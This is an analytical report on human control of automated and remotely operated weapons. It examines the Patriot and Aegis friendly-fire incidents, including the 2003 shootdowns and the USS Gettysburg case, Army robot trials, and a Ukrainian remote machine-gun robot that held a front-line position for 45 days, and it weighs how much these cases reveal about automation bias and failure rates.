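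One of the six events, a tabletop exercise, included a case without robots. Thirteen soldiers planned two attacks, first with no robots, then with the small set the Army might have in 2030 and the larger one it might have in 2040. They could say which option they preferred, and the exercise provided a comparison with no robots that the field trials lacked. However, it could not reproduce the conditions that make field trials worthwhile, in which robots can run out of battery or get stuck in a ditch.

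A survey experiment can separate the reasons for trust by varying the description of a weapon and comparing the answers. Brookings' *Trust but verify* reports one in which US service members could be sceptical of fighting alongside AI-enhanced weapons, and their willingness depended on technical, operational and oversight conditions. This counts against the assumption in some military plans that troops will trust AI automatically. But the participants judged only descriptions of weapons, and a person who accepts a weapon in a survey may still switch it off in the field, or stop checking it after a month without incidents.

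The Armaments Center has also begun to ask crews about their work in more detail. By March 2025 it had gathered evaluations of three crew configurations, which differed, for example, in how tasks were divided and which screens each person could see. It was combining these evaluations with NASA-TLX workload ratings and crew and system performance scores. Such a study could show whether one soldier could operate an armed robot that now takes two, and what that soldier would begin to overlook.

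## The combat record of automated air and missile defence

The soldiers in the Army's recent surveys judged prototypes, but air-defence crews have shared real firing decisions with computers since the 1980s. The best-documented case is Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the Army spent years trying to work out how its crews and computers had reached those decisions.

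### From radar contact to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van in which two people run the engagement. A battalion command post coordinates the batteries. When the radar detects an object, the computer follows it as a "track" and classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The computer can also label the track friendly, hostile or unknown. It uses the object's position, speed, electronic emissions and response to an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically.

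The operators add information the computer lacks, such as which flights are due back, and apply the rules for opening fire. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until an operator authorises it (management by consent). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (management by exception). The operator can still abort the missile in flight.

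John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked on Patriot, on and off, for more than 35 years. One of the manufacturer's engineers told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There is little friendly traffic at that height, and a mistaken shot would have mattered little in a nuclear war. Patriot covers the lower sky, where friendly aircraft also fly and tracks are much easier to confuse. Hawley calls its automatic logic "brittle" because it handles unusual or ambiguous situations badly. The mode also had few points at which an operator could influence an engagement without halting it. The Army therefore told crews in its first guidance not to use the mode.

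In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. Intercepting one takes too many steps in too little time for a person to control directly, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. Analysts have disputed how many Scuds Patriot stopped, but the Army regarded the result as a triumph. It then staffed the crews with less experienced people and trained them less. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that by 2002, official Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

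### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In the first of the 2003 shootings, a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Such a missile would have been heading for the battery's own radar, so the crew had reason to think they were the target, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. To save the Tornado, somebody had to doubt the classification, find evidence against it and stop the engagement within that time.

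It is not clear which mode the battery was in when it fired at the Tornado. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. Hawley places the second shooting in automatic mode. If both accounts are right, a person approved the shot at the Tornado. Management by consent would then have failed too, because the operator had little information beyond the incorrect label.

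After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before anything was fired. They left the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, where they could not fire. This arrangement set up the next accident, which Hawley describes in more detail:

1. Electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The tactical director at the battalion command post wanted to prepare for it, and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."
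3. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
4. Near the expected meeting point, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to look for the ballistic missile. It found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it.

The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. He meant "prepare", but because the launchers were the only remaining barrier to firing, his order amounted to "fire". Hawley doubts the crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft. Three airmen died in the two shootings.

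The second case also weakens the argument for allowing automatic fire only against ballistic missiles and requiring consent for everything else. Such a rule works only if the system classifies tracks correctly. The batteries had automatic fire set for ballistic missiles that night, and this did not protect the F/A-18, because the false track was labelled "ballistic missile".

### Two engagements out of eleven

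American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the 2003 campaign. Nine were successful shots at ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, a friendly-fire rate that the Army gives as 18 percent. The rate alarmed Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre, and he asked Hawley's laboratory for a study.

Two cases in eleven give a very weak estimate of how often Patriot makes such mistakes. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 percent, and even this range assumes that the engagements were independent. They were not, because the procedure behind the second shooting was a reaction to the first.

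The 18 percent figure also covers only the occasions on which a battery fired. The published accounts do not give the number of friendly flights that Patriot crews tracked, but if crews had tracked 10,000 and fired on two, the risk to each flight would have been 0.02 percent. A pilot would want to know that risk, while the 18 percent figure would be more relevant to a commander deciding whether to trust the next launch.

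After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, took away the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. Every shot now needed specific permission, which often takes longer to get than an incoming ballistic missile allows. Patriot did not fire again during the campaign, so it shot down no more friendly aircraft. Hawley notes that, luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. A friendly-fire rate of zero can therefore mean that the defence has practically stopped working.

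### Hawley's diagnosis

General Vane wanted to know how to keep crews alert through what he called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that expecting crews to stay alert was mostly unrealistic. Because of automation, operators now monitored engagements instead of running them, and people are poor at watching for rare events, as Mackworth's clock-watching experiments had shown in the 1940s. When something unusual did appear, operators could use up all the time they had working out what was happening.

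The crews' training made this worse. The Army's board of inquiry criticised it for emphasising "rote drills" over judgment, and called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Personnel practices put inexperienced people in key positions, and the prevailing culture was one of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode is selected. American rules required "positive human control" of such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined the term, and he found that having someone at the console often satisfied the requirement.

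This is automation bias at the scale of an organisation. Kahn and colleagues distinguish between following a wrong instruction from the machine and failing to act because the machine gave no alert. The Tornado shootdown fits the first form. The F/A-18 shootdown fits less neatly, because the director lost track of what the machine would do with his order rather than simply approving a wrong recommendation.

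In a 1992 paper on automation in air defence, Hawley warned the Army's system and training developers about using the automatic mode. Years later, one of the lead technical investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. This is good evidence that the danger was foreseeable, though it comes from Hawley himself. The paper could not have predicted the timing or number of accidents. Hawley says his field is good at predicting the kinds of error that will occur but very weak on when and how often.

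Stronger support comes from the Army's own tests, which had shown before 2003 that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers assumed that operators would catch these errors, but no test checked whether they could. Testers treated the soldiers' performance as "supportability" instead of as part of how well the system worked, and relied heavily on questionnaires to assess it. They often recorded human errors as training problems to be fixed later, and most were never fixed.

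Hawley's diagnosis leaves open how much improved training could help. The board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that the evidence available after launch should have led him to abort the missile. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. But if people are as bad at supervising automation as he says, even an expert crew may not be able to save a misclassified aircraft in under ten seconds. Training would then help mainly in slower or more ambiguous cases, and preventing errors in fast cases would depend on fixing the system's classification or its operating modes.

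### What the Army tried next

Hawley's team recommended developing crews with more expertise and redesigning the operators' role so that soldiers would actually make the final decision. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions a month later. It wanted people to have a stronger role in decisions and simulator training to include "unbriefed surprises".

The Army prepared new software and a larger command post, the Fire Coordination Center, modelled on the room from which a Navy crew fights an air battle. It was meant to replace the two-person crew that ran engagements from a van. A bigger team should understand the situation better, but its members need time to talk to each other, and the team still had to show that it could decide within seconds.

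The trial's poor result could not show whether the centre was a bad idea or the crew simply did not know how to use it. The test unit trained from autumn 2005 to summer 2006 and completed its scheduled events without reaching its performance goals. During the test, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network links, were still "all-too-frequent", in Hawley's words. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new version required more of its operators than the existing training standard prepared them for.

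By 2017 the Army had added oversight to the firing chain, and trainees learned to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was the acceptance that the system is not always right. But courses were not much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 kept appearing in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. The Air Force still held the authority to fire.

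Hawley would keep the automatic mode, because operators who insist on checking every shot will be overwhelmed in a mass ballistic missile attack. Distrusting a reliable system can also do as much harm as trusting a faulty one. He wants crews to learn from hard cases when to scrutinise the machine more closely, and developers to test human performance while they can still change the design. The hardest requirement may be for the organisation to stay wary through years without an accident. Nuclear submarine crews and air traffic controllers manage this, but Hawley thought Patriot units had not reached that standard.

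### The same decision on a Navy ship

Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, does much the same job as Patriot. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to show how organisations shape the use of similar technology.

| Function | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Identification by hand | The operator labels each track | The same |
| Automatic identification | One mode labels tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile | Separate settings query IFF in a chosen area, label tracks and remove false ones |
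| Help with firing | The computer ranks threats, and the crew fires | The computer flags threats, and the crew fires |
| Automatic firing | The computer fires at threats that meet set conditions unless a person stops it | The same |

The main technical difference is that an Aegis crew can switch on each kind of automatic identification separately, but the organisational differences are larger. The Army trained its crews to trust the machine, while the Navy gave responsibility to the people watching the screens. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns them that the IFF equipment may be faulty.

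These choices plausibly produced different habits, but the comparison cannot isolate their effect. A cruiser has room for a whole team and a Patriot van does not, so staffing alone might explain much of the difference. The two services also defend different things and face different mixes of targets.

The deadliest accident happened under the Navy's approach, when the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, had received warnings of an attack, and knew that an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before. This was a human error rather than an automation failure, and if anything the crew relied too little on the system's correct information.

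Doubting the equipment does not necessarily make a crew slower to shoot. The 1991 manual advises sailors who get no IFF reply to send aircraft to inspect the contact. But if time is short and the correct reply does not come, they must assume the contact is an enemy. Even a crew that knows transponders break may therefore fire on a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed.

### USS Gettysburg

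On the night of 21 December 2024, Greenwich time, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. American jets had struck Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis had answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Navy expected. According to Air Force Times, the cruiser fired one missile at each of two returning F/A-18s between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

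The ship had several ways of recognising its own side's aircraft, and nearly all of them were impaired.

| Source of identification | Its state that night |
|---|---|
| IFF | It had failed repeatedly during the voyage and was not working properly |
| Link 16, a data network on which aircraft report their positions | It had been unreliable for weeks, and was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. |
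| The ship's radar | The ship had reduced coverage to let a helicopter land, until shortly before the shots |
| A radar aircraft overhead | Its radar had a malfunction |
| Knowledge of the flight plan | The ship took no part in planning the strikes, and some of the crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed |

The watch changed at the same time. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the sailors who took over did not know about the IFF fault. The jets appeared on their screens as "unknown" (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment*, 2025), and the team took them for anti-ship missiles.

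The fault makes a silent contact much more likely to be friendly. Suppose nine of every ten contacts approaching the carrier are returning jets and the tenth is a missile, which never replies. If IFF gets a reply from 98 percent of the jets, about 15 percent of silent contacts are friendly. If a fault cuts the reply rate to 50 percent, about 82 percent are friendly. The screen looks the same in both cases, so a sailor who does not know about the fault will be far too sure that a silent contact is a missile.

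The Gettysburg case is best described as a human decision made on faulty automated information. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. This resembles automation bias, because the crew trusted unreliable equipment. But no published account describes the computer recommending the shots or firing by itself. The captain decided to engage, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the finding that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it.

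Accounts differ on how much the equipment mattered. The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists only a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", meaning colleagues who speak up. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed, although its article describes the IFF and radar malfunctions. Officials told reporters that the IFF problem was a software fault across the fleet and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting Aegis, which suggests that the equipment mattered.

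Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, made a more specific allegation in February 2025, before the findings came out. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, he writes that Aegis automatically sends an IFF query before a launch and blocks the shot if it gets a valid friendly reply. He alleges that software faults unknown to the crew were holding up some of these replies inside the system. The crew's screens and the automatic block would then have failed together, because both needed the same reply. Eyer relied on unnamed sources, but the investigation found that the ship's IFF display sometimes failed to show replies of this kind.

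People outside the ship could still have prevented the shootings. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' conclusion that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time, unlike the Patriot crew facing the Tornado, which had neither. But the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and a joint exercise planned for ten days lasted only two, so the staffs had little practice correcting one another.

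The strike group's chain of command uses what Eyer calls "command by negation". The captain in charge of air defence acts on his own authority, and the admiral's staff can overrule him at any time. This is management by exception applied to a person instead of a machine, and it failed predictably. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us," but the officer on watch for the strike group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The second missile left within about a minute of the first, and the investigators found that the admiral should have stopped it. Overseers who step in only when something goes wrong can be too late even when they are supervising an experienced officer.

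### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, local time, during the war with Iran. According to US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and all six crew members ejected safely.

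"Air defences" suggests ground-based missile batteries, possibly in an automatic mode, but the statement did not name a weapon. Two days later the Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) notes that this account came from three people familiar with initial reports and that TWZ could not confirm it. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites sources of Air & Space Forces Magazine who also pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter. The newspaper's and the magazine's sources may have relied on the same preliminary findings, so the two accounts do not necessarily confirm each other.

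Janes called the fighter account uncorroborated. Air Data News reported that the damage fitted a missile arriving from behind, and that neither government had confirmed what fired it. In December 2026 the Associated Press still attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences.

Nothing published so far shows that automation played any part. If the fighter account is correct, a pilot most likely misidentified three friendly aircraft, and the case should count as human error unless the investigation finds that a faulty display or data link misled him. If a ground battery fired, investigators would have to establish what mode it was in, how its screen labelled the aircraft and who approved the shots before they could attribute the error to automation. In either case, whoever fired was under real pressure to shoot, because one of the drones that got into Kuwait hit a base and killed six Americans.

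The same caution applies to an American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that another American aircraft had fired on it and that the investigation continues. This was friendly fire, but so far there is no reason to count it against automated air defence. The Pentagon announced at the same time that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", so anyone compiling such cases will now have to search for both terms.

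### Mechanisms without rates

Accident investigations are good at establishing how an accident happened. They show that an order can have an effect the officer did not intend when the computer is in automatic mode, and that a missing reply can mislead a crew that does not know its equipment is broken. One well-documented case proves that such errors can happen. When the same errors reappear in later tests, as they did with Patriot, they probably come from the design or the training and not just from the circumstances of one accident.

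These cases cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because the record is selective. A destroyed jet leads to an inquiry, but a crew that doubts the system's label for a target and holds its fire may leave no trace. Hawley mentions "close calls" with friendly aircraft in the 1991 war, but only as anecdotes. The number of accidents also depends on how they are defined. Kahn and colleagues list three Patriot incidents in 2003 because they include one in which somebody mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one. For the Red Sea, Air Force Times cites more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack the Navy before the Gettysburg shootings. Dividing the two mistaken shots by those 200 attempts would not give a figure comparable to Patriot's 18 percent, which is a share of the defenders' own engagements rather than of enemy attacks.

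The record also cannot show how well people would have done without automation. Without a computer label, the crew might have spared the Tornado, or they might still have mistaken it for an attacker, as the crew of the Vincennes did with an airliner. Crews without automation might also have missed some of the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot stopped. Accident reports rarely mention attackers that automation caught and people would have missed.

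For aircraft, evaluators could compare divisions of tasks by experiment. They could replay recorded radar tracks, including those of friendly jets with broken transponders, to crews with and without the computer's labels. They could also run the automatic mode by itself, then count the friendly aircraft shot down and the attackers missed in each arrangement. For ballistic missiles, a human-only team is hardly possible, because people cannot work through the steps of an interception in time. It is more useful there to compare ways of limiting the automatic mode, such as keeping launchers ready or on standby.

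## Ground robots holding positions in Ukraine

In the best-known success of an armed ground robot, a single machine reportedly held a front-line position in eastern Ukraine for 45 days in 2025 in place of infantry, without any Ukrainian losses there. The evidence comes from the unit that operated the robot and the company that built it, whereas most of the evidence about Patriot's mistakes came from official inquiries.

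The robot was a Droid TW 12.7, a tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun on a remotely controlled turret. It belonged to NC13, a company of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade that specialises in armed ground robots. According to The Insider's *Robots in arms*, the robot's task was to control a village crossroads that Russian troops regularly attacked, and they never got past it.

The dates of the mission are uncertain. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* places it in the summer of 2025, Kyiv Post in late October and early November, and Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought* in December. The first reports appeared on 15 November, which rules out December, and late October to early November is too short for a 45-day mission. NC13 was formed in September, so the mission must have started between the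 beginning of September and about 1 October if the company ran all of it. The December date probably comes from a video of the robot that the brigade's parent formation, the Third Army Corps, released that month.

### The people behind the robot

A spokesperson for the corps called the mission "Ukraine's first fully robotic defensive operation of a position", but the officials' description in Washington Technology includes people throughout. Aerial drones watched the area and transmitted any enemy movement. Once a threat was confirmed, an operator about ten kilometres away received a signal and fired the machine gun.

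NC13's commander, Mykola Zinkevych (callsign Makar), told Business Insider that a local command and observation post requested each deployment. He said a crew sheltering about four kilometres behind the line recharged the robot, serviced its gun and restocked its ammunition. The team therefore combined people with a remotely operated armed vehicle.

Some reports nevertheless call the robot autonomous. *Ukrainian TWW127 Robot Holds Infantry Position for 45 Days* (Smith), a machine-written news item, uses the word in its text, although its headline mentions remote operation. *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (OECD, 2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes an AI system that "directly engaged enemy forces". The entry bases the AI label on the robot's autonomous navigation and, oddly, its remote piloting.

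The robot can reportedly plot its own route. Business Insider said it was unclear to what extent the robot can navigate or fight without a person, and none of the accounts describes it choosing a target.

The division of tasks may have changed with the weather. According to the Telegraph's report on the mission, as summarised in Nasha Niva's *Secret weapon. Ukrainian robot machine gunner held off Russia for six weeks*, the robot stopped Russian groups that tried to slip through in fog, rain and snow, when aerial drones could not scout. The operator would then have had to rely mainly on the robot's own cameras to tell an attacker from a villager or a friendly patrol, and nobody has published how well that worked.

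### Present for 92 percent of the time, or for half of it

Zinkevych told Business Insider that the robot left its post every two days for about four hours of maintenance. His interview is the first-hand source for this cycle, which other outlets repeated. If the robot was away for four hours in every 48, then

availability = (48 − 4) ÷ 48 = 0.917

or about 92 percent. Over 45 days, it would have been absent for some 90 hours, or nearly four days. The unit later bought extra battery packs at its own expense, which cut the maintenance to two hours and would have raised availability to 96 percent.

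The four hours may not include the drive to and from the service crew. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian ground robot takes over trench duty, holds line for 45 days* gives the robot's top speed as 7 kilometres an hour. The eight-kilometre round trip would take about 69 minutes at that speed, and longer in mud.

A bigger problem is that the same commander described a different schedule to the robot's manufacturer, DevDroid. He told the company in an interview that the robot moved forward each day and withdrew to a covered location each evening, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*. The Insider describes the same routine. Neither account gives the hours, but if the robot was in position for twelve hours a day, its availability would be only 50 percent.

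| Schedule | Hours at the position in 48 | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Away for two hours every two days | 46 | 96% |
| Away for four hours every two days | 44 | 92% |
| Four hours of maintenance plus the drive | 43 | 89% |
| Forward for twelve hours each day | 24 | 50% |

UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Ground Drone With Machine Gun Defends Frontline Position Solo* also describes the robot as deployed daily, but it relies on the corps' announcement. Ukrinform's *AFU showcase ground robot holding frontline position for 45 days* quotes the announcement as saying that the robot "went on combat duty" for 45 consecutive days, which fits either schedule. The evidence for the daily routine therefore comes mainly from the DevDroid interview.

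Both of Zinkevych's descriptions could be true if the robot watched the crossroads by day, hid nearby at night and went back for maintenance every second evening. In that case, 92 percent would be the share of time it was not in maintenance, and it would have been at the crossroads only about half the time. He also told Business Insider that it served at several positions, so it may have spent even less time at any one of them. No published log shows how much time it spent at the crossroads, and the published accounts don't include who guarded the crossroads when it was away.

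### Counting the hidden staff

The claim that the robot replaced three to six soldiers also comes from Zinkevych, as reported by The Telegraph. He was estimating the size of the infantry team the robot stood in for, and he did not subtract the people who kept the robot running. In an interview with Liuksikov (2025), *The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology*, he said that a ground robot "does not replace people", because people still have to operate, maintain and improve it.

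No source gives the size of the team. A rough count might start with two operators on twelve-hour shifts and two people to service the robot. This leaves out the drone pilots and the command post, since infantry at the crossroads would have needed them too. Using four people in place of three to six infantry would save two soldiers at most and could require one more.

The true number may be higher. When Kyiv Post visited the brigade's robot unit in November 2025, a junior and a senior operator were working together to free one robot stuck on a muddy road. Another staff member watched more than 25 video feeds to help the commander follow the battle. Half a dozen or more parts of the brigade typically had to coordinate to evacuate one wounded soldier by robot.

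The reduction in exposure is much clearer. Over 45 days, three to six soldiers would have spent 135 to 270 soldier-days at the crossroads, while the robot's team apparently spent none there. According to War on the Rocks, a robot fleet still needs people, but fewer of them in the "kill zone", the strip along the front where drones seek out and attack anything that moves.

A fair count of soldiers' exposure has to include the trips they make to recover disabled robots, which can reverse some of this gain. Zinkevych considers it unacceptable to risk a life "for a piece of metal", and his brigade sends other robots to fetch damaged ones when it can. Other units have fewer options, and Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* describes soldiers of the 33rd Mechanized Brigade walking several kilometres under threat of drone attack to recover robots with dead batteries or tracks stuck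 in mud.

### Batteries, ammunition and training

The corps officials quoted in Washington Technology said there is "never enough" battery charge or ammunition. Their remedy for the shortage of charge is a larger battery, or two to four batteries per robot.

The gun's small ammunition supply severely limits how long it can fire. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* gives the turret's capacity as 300 rounds. This type of gun fires roughly 500 rounds a minute, so a full load lasts about 36 seconds of continuous fire, or about a dozen three-second bursts. On the two-day schedule, that load had to last 48 hours. It may be plenty for pinning down a few men trying to cross a road, but a larger attack from several directions could empty the gun in minutes, and the robot would then have to drive back for more ammunition during the fighting. The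 accounts do not give the number of attacks, their size or the rounds fired, so they don't show how close the robot came to running out.

One official told Washington Technology that a ground robot meets far more obstacles than an aerial drone, and that a drone pilot cannot simply switch to running ground missions. Recruits from civilian fields often need up to six weeks of instruction, and NC13's course lasts a month and a half, about as long as the mission. Zinkevych says teaching someone to fire through a remote turret is harder than training an ordinary machine-gunner. Some brigades cannot spare soldiers for the few months that training may take, according to Open Forum's *Metal goes first*.

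Replacing a lost robot can also be slow. DevDroid quotes $26,000 to $29,000 and delivery within 45 days. But Zinkevych told Liuksikov that robots bought by the state mostly take four to eight months to reach a combat unit from the manufacturer, while requirements at the front change every two months.

Holding a position with a robot requires a working communications link. The Droid had a Starlink satellite receiver and anti-jamming electronics. Russian units lost much of their satellite access in February 2026, when unregistered Starlink terminals in Ukraine stopped working. The Insider reports that most had to return to radio control, which hills and jamming interrupt, and that some operators had to stay close to their robots, which put them back in danger. The loss of a shared network can disable robots along the whole front at once, leaving many gaps where a fault in one robot would leave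 only one.

### Missions, losses and failures in 2026

Ukraine now uses ground robots on a large scale, but mostly for work other than holding positions. Its Defence Ministry counted 203,019 supply and evacuation missions from January to November 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The monthly total rose from 7,511 in January to 31,769 in November. An army officer told The Insider that supply and evacuation made up 47 percent of all ground-robot missions and engineering about 25 percent. The rest were combat and special tasks, and holding a position is only one of these.

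Part of the growth came from more units adopting robots. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* reports that the number of units using them rose from 117 to 230 between January and May, while monthly missions rose from 7,500 to 14,000. Monthly missions per unit fell slightly, from 64 to 61, so the average unit was not using robots more often.

The totals also leave out failures, such as a robot hitting a mine on the way, because they count only completed missions. Units document these missions to earn points towards new equipment, and specialists then verify the records. The Lowy Institute cites a Ukrainian officer who said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. Without a count of attempts, nobody can work out the success rate from November's total.

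Comparing missions with deliveries suggests that many robots are not in regular use. Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 robots to front-line units in 2025, according to the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. The missions counted in January 2026 equalled one for every two of those robots. Some robots were probably laying mines or fighting, which this count excludes, and others may have been in storage, under repair or already destroyed.

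Reported loss rates vary widely. A company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal (2025) that his unit had lost two robots in its last 60 missions. The Insider reports that supply robots near Pokrovsk survived two sorties on average. *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that robots that once lasted 12 to 15 missions now last three or four near Kupiansk, because of mines and small explosive drones that pilots steer by camera.

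The Droid would have made about 22 maintenance trips in 45 days on the two-day schedule. If each trip had carried the same risk as one of these missions, its chances of surviving all of them would have been roughly as follows:

| Where the rate comes from | Loss per mission | Chance of surviving 22 missions |
|---|---|---|
| 92nd Assault Brigade, 2025 | 3% | 47% |
| The Kupiansk commander's earlier experience | 7–8% | 15–22% |
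| Near Kupiansk, August 2026 | 25–33% | Under 0.2% |
| Near Pokrovsk | 50% | Practically none |

These rates come largely from supply robots on routes that the enemy watches, and an armed robot that stays hidden most of the time may be safer. But the robot's survival may have depended as much on its position at the crossroads as on its design. Russian troops reportedly never hit it or realised it was a machine, so the mission did not test how it copes with damage or with an enemy who knows to look for a robot.

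Robots can be a good choice even when many are lost. In the MAUL evacuation of November 2025, named after the armoured robot that finally succeeded, six attempts failed and six robots were lost before a seventh attempt brought out a soldier who had been wounded 33 days earlier. The state pays about $340,000 when a soldier dies, enough to buy around twelve Droids. But a position that depends on robots needs new ones as fast as the enemy destroys the old ones.

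Armed robots have also failed when used in larger numbers. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports an assault in which Russian drones defeated the robots. Robots moving towards the enemy are easier to find than one waiting under cover, but the assault still shows that an operation without soldiers depends on control of the air.

Counts of enemy losses are no more reliable. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally was only 3,213 for the whole period since 2022. Independent analysts who count only losses visible in photographs and videos had recorded 207 Ukrainian and 71 Russian robots lost by 1 April 2026. These figures are minimums, and the Ukrainian figure is higher partly because Ukraine uses far more robots.

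### A comparison nobody made

The claim of zero losses is almost true by definition, because nobody was at the position. The number of lives the robot saved depends on how many infantrymen would have died there in the same 45 days, and neither the unit nor the maker has published figures for a similar crossroads held by soldiers. If the Russians made only a few weak attempts to take it, three soldiers in a cellar might also have held it without losses.

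Nearly everything known about the mission comes from Zinkevych, his corps or DevDroid. The corps' video shows the robot moving through a line of trees and firing, but not how long it fought. A second officer confirmed the story to Kyiv Post, but he belongs to the same brigade. NC13 raises money from the public for its robots and DevDroid sells them, so both benefit from a good story. The story may still be true, and the details about batteries and maintenance are the kind that a crew would know. But Kohanets's *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers* reports that the corps ran more than 18,000 ground-robot missions in its first year, and a unit naturally publicises its best ones.

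The case is good evidence that a remotely operated gun, with regular maintenance and people watching from the air, can keep returning to a position during six weeks of combat. The US Army's robot trials lasted days or weeks and did not take place in combat. The case is much weaker evidence that robots can replace infantry in general. According to Ukrainska Pravda (2026), the hardest problem Ukrainian engineers are working on is building a robot that can fight even roughly as well as infantry. The Lowy Institute notes that Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear trenches and buildings and to hold ground.

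War on the Rocks traces a figure of up to 30 percent fewer casualties to a 2024 General Staff model of what systematic use of robots could achieve. Euromaidan Press later reported that the General Staff credits robots with cutting casualties by up to 30 percent. This sounds like a measured result, but it may be the same forecast.

Ukraine could properly compare robots with infantry without new technology, since it already logs robot missions in DELTA, its battlefield management system. A brigade would choose similar positions in advance, some held by infantry and some by robots. For each position, it would record the attacks, the breakthroughs, the hours of cover and the time people spent exposed, including on recovery trips. Commanders would probably send robots to the most dangerous positions, which would make the robots look less effective than they are. Comparing the same position before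 and after a robot took over would reduce that bias, provided the enemy attacked about as hard in both periods.

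## What the evidence means for meaningful human control

A person fired the Ukrainian robot's machine gun remotely, but in fog he may not have seen enough to tell an attacker from a villager. Those who call for meaningful human control want the person operating a weapon to also know enough to decide whether to use it.

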